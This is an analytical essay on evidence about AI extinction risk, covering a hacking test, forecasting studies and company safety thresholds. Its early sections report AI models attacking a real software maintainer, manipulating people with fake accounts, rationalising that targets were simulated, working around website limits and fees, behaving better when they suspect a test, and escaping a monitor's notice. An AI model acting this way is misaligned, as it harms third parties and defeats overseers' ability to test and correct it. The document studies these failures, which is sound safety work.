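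After about four statements were added, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 statements added. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Several other models also often continued in situations where, if asked, they said the attack would do harm. The size of this gap between their answers and their actions depended on how the question was worded.

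Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for claiming that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it found instructions for an AI coding assistant among the project's files and inferred that the maintainer must be an AI, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning". They guess that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that allowed them to finish the task, but they had no access to the training data and describe their evidence as indirect.

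Yudkowsky and Soares and their critics had set out their views before this incident, which fits both. On the pessimistic reading, companies tried to train a helpful model and also got a drive to finish tasks that can override what people want. The replay supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point that a model's friendly answers are poor evidence of what it will do. On the optimistic reading, the model cut corners and made excuses, as people do, and researchers caught it and worked out much of what went wrong. Barnett and colleagues had already named reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, as one of the most plausible future risks. If both theories made such an incident about equally likely, it shouldn't change anyone's belief much.

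Misbehaviour that served no assigned task would be more informative, especially if a model pursued the same hidden aim across many unrelated jobs. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably just trying to complete its task. In an April risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic likewise said it didn't believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals", though it had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete tasks. These assessments are evidence against the idea that current models are already working on a secret plan. They are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's view, since a strong enough drive to finish tasks could also make a far more capable AI dangerous.

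Even so, an attempted attack on one software project is far from extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks the path to catastrophe into steps, including real effects, their spread, people failing to intervene successfully and people failing to recover. It points out that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the rest. The July test is good evidence that a model may attempt something harmful without being instructed to, but it provides little evidence about whether a more capable model would succeed or whether people could recover.

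### Why newer models behaved better

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Newer Anthropic models did so in at most 1% of runs.

This could be iteration working as optimists say it does, with a company finding a fault and removing it within months. But the newer models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Suppose a model attacks in 60% of the runs where it suspects nothing and never attacks where it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 95% of runs, its overall attack rate falls to 3% without any change in its behaviour outside tests.

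AISI says it can't confidently attribute the drop to better alignment. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

A different suspicion, that the target is fake, can make models look worse than they are, because they may attack when they would spare a real person. GPT-6 Astra correctly labelled the results of its actions as fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% is hard to interpret. However, Mythos 5 wrongly labelled real people as simulated, and OpenAI found signs of models mistaking real work for a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model labels everything as fake.

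Good behaviour becomes less informative as models get better at recognising tests. If a model with bad goals can spot nearly every test, its probability of passing approaches that of a model with good goals, as in the top row of the Bayes table. Researchers could recover some of the information by making tests indistinguishable from ordinary work, or by detecting and suppressing the model's suspicion that it is being tested. If newer models still rarely attacked under these conditions, that would be real evidence of improvement.

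### Failures in ordinary work

The July test concerned hacking, but similar behaviour occurs in more ordinary tasks. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, bypassed a token or fee requirement for access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could download. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. In most cases, Claude met an obstacle and worked around it instead of stopping.

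Anthropic called the effects minimal and the cases much less severe than its earlier hacking incidents. It also thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the cases, according to a Korean summary of the review, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). But people give AI vague instructions every day, so a system that is safe only when its instructions are precise isn't very safe.

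Both sides can also find support in these cases. The models resemble an overeager employee more than an alien mind, which fits the view of Barnett and colleagues. But they also treat restrictions as obstacles to a goal. MIRI expects this behaviour to become more common as AI gets better at long tasks, so whether it does is a fair test of MIRI's theory.

Serious incidents appear to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. In all four, the testers had told Claude that it had no internet access when it did.

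The search may have missed some cases. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's bad reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A low average rate is also weak evidence of how a model would behave in an unusual situation, and having a real chance to take over the world would be a very unusual one. Anthropic found about one serious incident per 120 million transcripts overall, but in AISI's test Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five.

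A model can behave better than its predecessors and still be more dangerous. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its "best-aligned model" but said it probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any model the company had released. Anthropic compared it to a skilled mountain guide, whose clients go to more dangerous places. If a new model fails half as often but each failure does ten times as much damage, the expected damage is five times as high.

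### Whether there will be warning shots

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that could prompt people to act. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares don't rule out such events, but they think "superintelligences don't give warning shots", because an AI able to defeat humanity wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that people could stop at the last moment. Any AI disaster that people survive will therefore probably come from a much weaker system.

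People could draw the wrong lesson from such a disaster. Suppose a terrorist uses AI to create a deadly disease. AI companies might argue that the danger comes from bad people, and that the companies must quickly build better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might say that the model was too stupid to notice and that a smarter one would be safer.

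Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the warning would be clear. They argue that the damage an AI does needn't grow in proportion to its progress towards superintelligence, and that people could get used to slightly more serious escape attempts until one succeeded. They compare this with Covid, after which governments didn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though nobody could rule out that a laboratory leak had started the pandemic.

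The opposing view is that flawed AIs will fail visibly first, because the first AI to attempt a takeover will probably be one that overestimates its chances. Suppose many AIs are secretly preparing a takeover and each needs six years, but their estimates of the time needed average six years with a standard deviation of one year. If each AI attacks when it thinks it is ready, the earliest attempt comes on average after about 4.5 years with ten AIs and about 2.8 years with a thousand. A premature attack would probably fail and could turn the world against AI development.

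This argument depends on the AIs making independent mistakes. A thousand copies of one model might all make the same estimate, so they would count as one. If three different models were preparing, the first would move after about 5.2 years, when it would be much closer to being ready. Very cautious AIs might also wait until they were almost certain to win. And if AI improves fast enough, a newer model could be ready before an older one had made its mistake. The argument is strongest in a slow takeoff with many different AI systems, and it offers little reassurance if one company's AI gets far ahead.

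To serve as a warning, a failed attack also has to change what people do. They must notice it, trace it to AI, blame the race for more capable AI instead of one careless user, and have a workable response ready. If each step had a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, an incident would serve as a warning 24% of the time. With five independent incidents, the chance that at least one did so would be about 75%. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to grow used to such incidents, in which case the incidents wouldn't be independent.

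They also think AI companies are badly placed to learn from accidents. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers identified a probable cause, worn wiring near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares say AI companies just retrain a misbehaving model until it misbehaves less often. The replay of the July test went further. Within three months, researchers had found a specific pattern of bad reasoning and measured it in several models, but they still couldn't say what in the training had caused it, which an engineer would most want to know.

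Yudkowsky and Soares think a smaller disaster could still lead to a useful response. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States invaded Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a shock tends to advance whatever plans people have ready, so anyone hoping an AI accident will lead to a treaty should prepare the treaty now.

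### Questions that may stay open too long

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, thinks it is a mistake to wait for the evidence to settle the matter. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. This is a rough figure that reflects how many of the most basic debates about AI safety are unresolved. Irving expects them to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course, and calls for a pause in AI development now.

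According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving names four skills an AI would need to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts from people, and planning and coordination between AI agents. Irving considers these very close to what companies already deliberately train for. Mythos 5 used crude forms of the first two in July, when it tried to plant malicious code and to win over the maintainer with fake accounts. Developers can more easily measure improvement in such skills than test what an AI would use them for.

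An unresolved debate doesn't by itself justify a figure of 50%. Someone equally unsure about the arguments could start from 5% or 90%, depending on how likely they already thought bad goals were. But Irving's case for acting doesn't depend on the exact number, because it requires only that the risk be large and the decisive evidence come late. Adler and Quirk could recommend caution at much lower odds for the same reason.

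The second view seems right for some questions and too pessimistic for others. Researchers can find out fairly soon whether the newer Claude models would still behave well if they suspected nothing, and whether models work around restrictions more often as they take on longer tasks. The answers would change how likely a reasonable person thinks each theory is, but they wouldn't show how an AI behaves when it first has a real chance to take over.

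Irving said in an interview with Tom Reed that slowing down might require fewer than ten people to agree, mainly the heads of AI companies and the leaders of a few countries. Irving added that none of the company heads wants to hear the argument for slowing down alone.

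## What forecasters expect to learn from milestones

If the biggest questions about AI risk stay open as long as Irving fears, people will have to judge the risk by smaller events along the way. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two studies of how much such events would change people's minds. Participants estimated the chance that AI would destroy humanity by 2100, then estimated it again assuming some earlier event had happened. Many were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predicting world events.

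### Measuring what a milestone would reveal

Both studies rank events by their value of information, which is how much learning the answer to one question is expected to change a belief about another. Suppose you put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and you think some milestone has a 30% chance of happening. If it happens, you will raise your estimate to 20%. If it doesn't, you will lower it to 5.7%. Your expected shift is

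0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4.3 ≈ 6 points.

The other numbers determine the 5.7%, because the average of your possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, has to equal your present one (0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5.7% ≈ 10%). If you already expected to end up higher or lower, you should change your estimate now. An alarming event can have a very low value of information if it is unlikely enough.

The institute doesn't measure the shift in points. It uses a logarithmic score, on the grounds that going from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than going from 15% to 18%. If your estimate moves from *q* to *p*, the size of the change is

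*D* = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)),

and the value of information is the average of *D* over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely each is. The researchers then divide this by the value of a crystal ball that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen.

The choice of measure makes a large difference. In the example, a crystal ball would move your estimate by 18 points on average, and the milestone would move it a third as much. On the logarithmic measure, the milestone scores only about 7% as high as the crystal ball. An event that scores a few per cent on that measure can therefore still change someone's mind quite a lot.

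### Eleven people on each side

In the spring of 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the paper in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

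The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% over the project, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap.

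Participants and researchers suggested about 250 informative events. The researchers turned the best into forecasting questions, most of which resolve by 2030. The table gives each group's median answers to six of these questions.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
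| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
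| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| American economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the two risks in a row needn't average out to the group's overall estimate.

The median person on either side would have learned nothing from faster economic growth, a law requiring tests before AI is deployed, or AI writing academic reviews and popular apps by itself. The participants thought these events, though common in arguments about AI, had too little to do with whether AI would kill everyone. Many also didn't consider 4% growth especially surprising.

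For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated this mainly as a sign that convincing evidence had appeared, not simply as a reason to follow their peers. But it is a poor milestone to watch for, because it doesn't specify what that evidence would be. The two groups also trusted different people. If leading alignment researchers halved their risk estimates, the concerned group would become much less worried, while the median sceptic's view wouldn't change.

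The METR question was the most useful for reducing disagreement between the two sides. Some version of it was the best choice for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. For the median pair, it would be expected to close about 5% of the gap.

The report calls that pair Blake and Yael. Blake puts the risk at 0.2% and Yael puts it at 22.9%. If METR finds the dangerous abilities, Yael's estimate rises to 30.5% and Blake's barely changes, so the gap widens. If METR doesn't find them, Yael's estimate drops to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to about 19 points. Blake thinks there is a 15% chance that METR will find them, and Yael thinks the chance is 31.5%. At a compromise probability of 22%, the gap narrows by about one point on average.

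That point comes entirely from taking Blake's lower probability into account. On Yael's own figures, the expected gap does not change, since Yael can't expect to become less worried on average. So the best shared milestone would narrow the gap between the groups mainly by not happening, as the sceptics expected. The finding would raise the sceptics' median tenfold to 1%, but they thought it very unlikely.

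A sceptic's low starting estimate also limits how much they can expect any event to raise it. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1%.

### What they disagreed about

The two groups hardly disagreed about whether powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that someone would develop, by 2100, AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Such AI would meet the lower definitions of superintelligence, so even the sceptics, who put the risk at about one in a thousand, expected superintelligence in that sense this century.

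The two groups expected very different things to follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought a long tail of tasks would still need people, or that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm. They also thought it would be very hard to kill every human, but that explains only part of the gap. The concerned group's median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100 was still 32%, compared with 1% for the sceptics.

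The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group put the chance of at least one severe outcome at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, since the concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100 and the sceptics spread it over centuries.

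Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Each side thought the other's scenario required a long chain of events. If five independent events each have an even chance of going well, the risk of extinction is 3% when all five must go wrong for humanity to die out, but 97% when all five must go right for humanity to survive. Benchmark results cannot show which of these is the right way to set up the problem.

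Rosenberg and colleagues found that concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that their position might require such arguments, because anyone predicting a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good track records is a strong sign that the concerned participants' argument is wrong too. That last claim seems too strong to me, because most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from political questions that resolve within two years, and nobody has shown that anyone can forecast technology well over 75 years.

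### Looking for better questions

In the institute's other study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for more informative milestones by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters, most for about an hour. Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. They then named events that would change that estimate, usually at three successive dates, so the answers formed a branching tree.

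The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters rated each in about a minute, and the researchers chose a much smaller set for closer study, which took about 20 minutes a question. Eleven experts also rated some of these. The average risk estimate was 0.25% among the superforecasters and about 17% among the experts.

For comparison, seven or eight superforecasters rated ten of the most popular AI questions from two public forecasting sites. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. The comparison favors the interview questions, because the public sites weren't trying to find questions that bear on extinction. Two of the popular questions, about AI-made films and language models playing chess, scored 0.00%. The table shows some of the best questions from the interviews, scored as a share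 of the value of knowing the outcome in advance.

| Milestone | By | Chance (superforecasters) | Score (superforecasters) | Score (experts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and the world's response does little | 2050 | 6% | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI systems lock many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 16% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
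| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 38% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level germs will be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 39% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| A leading company's AI behaves deceptively | 2030 | 32% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 34% | 0.4% | 14.7% |

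The ranking is fragile. The top question for 2030, about AI systems locking people out of ordinary life, owes most of its score to one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their risk estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Without that answer, the question's average score would fall from 3.6% to about 0.5%, and the ninefold advantage would shrink by about a third. Only four to six experts answered each question. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no question in either group scored significantly higher than another.

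Forecasters could learn much more from several milestones together than from any one of them. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters about every combination of outcomes for four of their best questions: the lockout, the germs, the million deaths and the power-seeking AI. If all four events happened, the superforecasters' average estimate would rise almost elevenfold, from just under 1% to about 10%. If none did, it would fall by about 70%. The adversarial collaboration asked about only one event at a time, so its figure of 5% for the best question understates what people might learn from everything that happens by 2030.

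The experts also expected to learn far more from later events. Their questions for 2050 and 2070 scored 5.9% on average, compared with 0.6% for 2030. This is a problem for anyone hoping to wait for evidence, because the experts' best question resolves in 2070, and the median concerned participant in the other study expected AI to be in charge by 2045.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of this study asked why the experts thought a disaster would make extinction more likely, when it might also frighten governments into acting. Forecasters in the adversarial collaboration seem mostly to have treated each event as a sign of what kind of world they were in, rather than as a cause of higher or lower risk, and the experts may have done the same. If so, these numbers can't show whether a warning shot would itself make people safer.

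### Events that already fit the wording

Most of the 2030 questions are still open, but some events of 2026 seem to meet their terms. The clearest case is the question about AI solving a famous mathematics problem, which covers the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list, and the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists. A panel must agree that people found the key pieces of the solution by prompting an AI, and Alpöge's account of working with Claude fits that description well.

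The concerned group had given this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%. It happened more than three years before the deadline, but by the participants' own account it should hardly change their estimates of the risk. The sceptics' median estimate would be 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's would be slightly lower if it happened. People who already expect AI to become very capable may learn little about its danger from seeing an impressive capability.

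The question about deception has probably also been settled. A public report from a leading AI company that one of its most advanced models behaved deceptively is enough for a positive answer. Anthropic made such a report in October, when it called Claude Mythos 5's conduct in the July hacking test "a severe form of dishonesty". Superforecasters had said that a positive answer would roughly triple their risk estimates on average, while experts expected theirs to change by only about a tenth.

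But the expert who suggested that milestone had in mind a deployed system that did something bad, followed by an investigation showing it wasn't a mistake. A company's report of deception in a laboratory exercise would also count under the question as written. Forecasters who pictured a serious incident may find that the actual event changes their risk estimates much less than they said it would.

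The power-seeking question has the opposite problem, because the AI behaviour it describes has already happened and the outcome now depends on how a company chooses to react. The listed behaviours include hacking and trying to manipulate people, and Mythos 5 did both in July. But the question also requires the developer to try to disable or destroy the system. OpenAI's two-week pause in training after its agents compromised its infrastructure probably doesn't qualify.

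Rosenberg and colleagues recognise this difficulty. When asked about an AI resisting shutdown, a worried person may imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic may imagine something that only technically counts. They might then seem to disagree about what the event means when they are picturing different events.

### How good the forecasts have been

The institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, included near-term forecasts that can now be checked. The median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, about ten years earlier than the superforecasters' median and five years earlier than the experts'.

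In 2025 the institute scored the tournament forecasts whose outcomes were known by then. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, but the groups were about equally accurate across all subjects. The institute found no clear link between how accurate people had been and how much long-run risk they had forecast. The tournament's short-term results therefore give no reason to prefer either side's view of extinction.

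More recent forecasts have also been too slow. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he too guessed low on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, predicting a top score of 32% by the end of the year when models had reached 94% by September.

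These errors concern revenue and test scores, not extinction. But the forecasts of every group except the company leaders were too low, which bears directly on the sceptics' argument about timing. One sceptic said their view would be substantially different if the question had been about the 22nd century or later. Someone who thinks the danger is real but centuries away should become more worried whenever AI progresses much faster than they forecast, unless they have a separate reason to think the last steps will be slow.

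Many forecasters seem to think that current trends lead to superintelligent AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a poll from April and May 2026 that asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

The word "every" may explain some of that delay. A single occupation that AI couldn't yet do would push back the date even if AI had long since taken over research, and the endpoint argument doesn't require AI to master every profession. The poll also predates the Riemann proof and METR's November results. Even so, people who had been repeatedly surprised by the speed of AI progress expected the broadest milestone to take more than 20 years.

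### Whether surprises changed anyone's mind

There is little direct evidence on what forecasters expect to learn from milestones, and it is mixed. The adversarial collaboration took place just after GPT-4 came out, when politicians were starting to take AI risk seriously. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their risk estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited the reaction of governments and the public, and one of those three went from 60% to 30%.

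Yet members of the same group often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their views. People may not know very well what would change their minds, which would be a serious problem for a method that relies on asking them. Some answers also changed when people spent more time thinking. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 37%, assuming AI caused two disasters of growing size by 2030. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, with individual answers ranging from 6% to 90%.

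Two of seven superforecasters in the *Conditional Trees* study raised their estimates between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The other five didn't change theirs. McCaslin and colleagues say the increases could have come from events in those months or simply from working through scenarios.

A better test would be to ask the same people again now, because they wrote down in advance how much certain events should change their forecasts, and a few of those events seem to have happened. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking them again as questions resolve from 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series on a forecasting website, lets anyone forecast the extinction question together with four of the most informative milestones. That could help with the small samples, though the people who choose to take part may not resemble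 either of the original groups.

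## Whether rules built on milestones lose sight of long-run risk

Forecasters expect to learn little about the danger from any single milestone, yet the largest AI companies base their safety rules on milestones. These rules set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Supporters say thresholds let people prepare for long-run risk while they still disagree about it. Critics say thresholds break one large danger into many small decisions, none of which ever looks important enough to stop for.

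### How a threshold works

Under rules built on milestones, a company names a dangerous ability, tests each new model for it, and must put particular safeguards in place if a model has it. The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is AI that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. For such models, Anthropic maintains filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who can bypass the filters, and protection against theft.

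Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, called rules like this "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In his version, a company that can't get the safeguards ready in time delays the model. Under such a rule in an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy or even store a model only if the model was well short of the next threshold or the required safeguards were already working.

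Company frameworks have since served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

### Three definitions of automated AI research

AI that does AI research is the threshold closest to superintelligence, because it could start recursive improvement. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

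| Company | Threshold | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research | A list of security, monitoring and alignment work, with delay only in certain situations |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Stronger security |
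| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| DeepMind, acceleration | Use of AI substantially speeds up AI progress, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate | Stronger security, and a documented safety argument before large-scale use |
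| DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same, with still stronger security |

These speeds are further apart than they look because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9²). OpenAI's Critical pace would fit five years into one, equivalent to an increase of about 59,000-fold (9⁵). A company could therefore go far beyond Anthropic's threshold without reaching the speed at which OpenAI promises to stop.

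OpenAI sets the strictest consequence on paper, but *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company never defines which safeguards would meet the Critical standard. It also notes that self-improvement was the only risk category with no outside evaluator in the published safety assessment of GPT-5.5. So OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had to stop and when it could resume.

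### Anthropic's change in February 2026

Anthropic committed in its original 2023 policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It dropped that unilateral commitment when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

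Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If one careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast AI advances, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations once one of its models has passed its AI research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

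Neither promise covers a close race against careless competitors, which is probably the most dangerous situation. Anthropic would answer that stopping alone achieves little in such a race. This is reasonable for one company's decision, but the others make similar exceptions. OpenAI has said it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025). Google DeepMind presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which may protect society only if other developers adopt them.

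If each company will stop only when the others do, then whether they all stop or all continue, none has a reason to change course alone. A threshold sets the point at which they should stop, but someone outside the companies has to check that they all do. Anthropic says the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the leading developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October filing for its stock market listing as saying it won't slow down alone.

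### What happened at the threshold

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model reaches the lower level if it can automate entry-level research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The model had passed most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR agreed with the conclusion but said that Anthropic's report had not adequately supported it (METR, 2026).

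The rewritten policy has only one threshold for AI research, and Anthropic has clarified it twice. In April it specified that AI must double the pace of overall progress, not just researchers' productivity. In July it added that the pace must actually rise. If progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, and AI only restores the old rate, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been. The company argues that in this case the trend might well continue without accelerating. It says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

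Both clarifications are sensible, and Anthropic says they better express what it originally meant. But they also make the threshold harder to cross, and Anthropic made them as its models were approaching it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is making a definition more precise or raising the threshold to avoid crossing it.

In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under two and a figure above two described as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk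 from the July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that on 5 November METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's model improvement had risen 1.9-fold since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

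The next day, Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", as quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The statements are compatible because, under Anthropic's definition, an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one.

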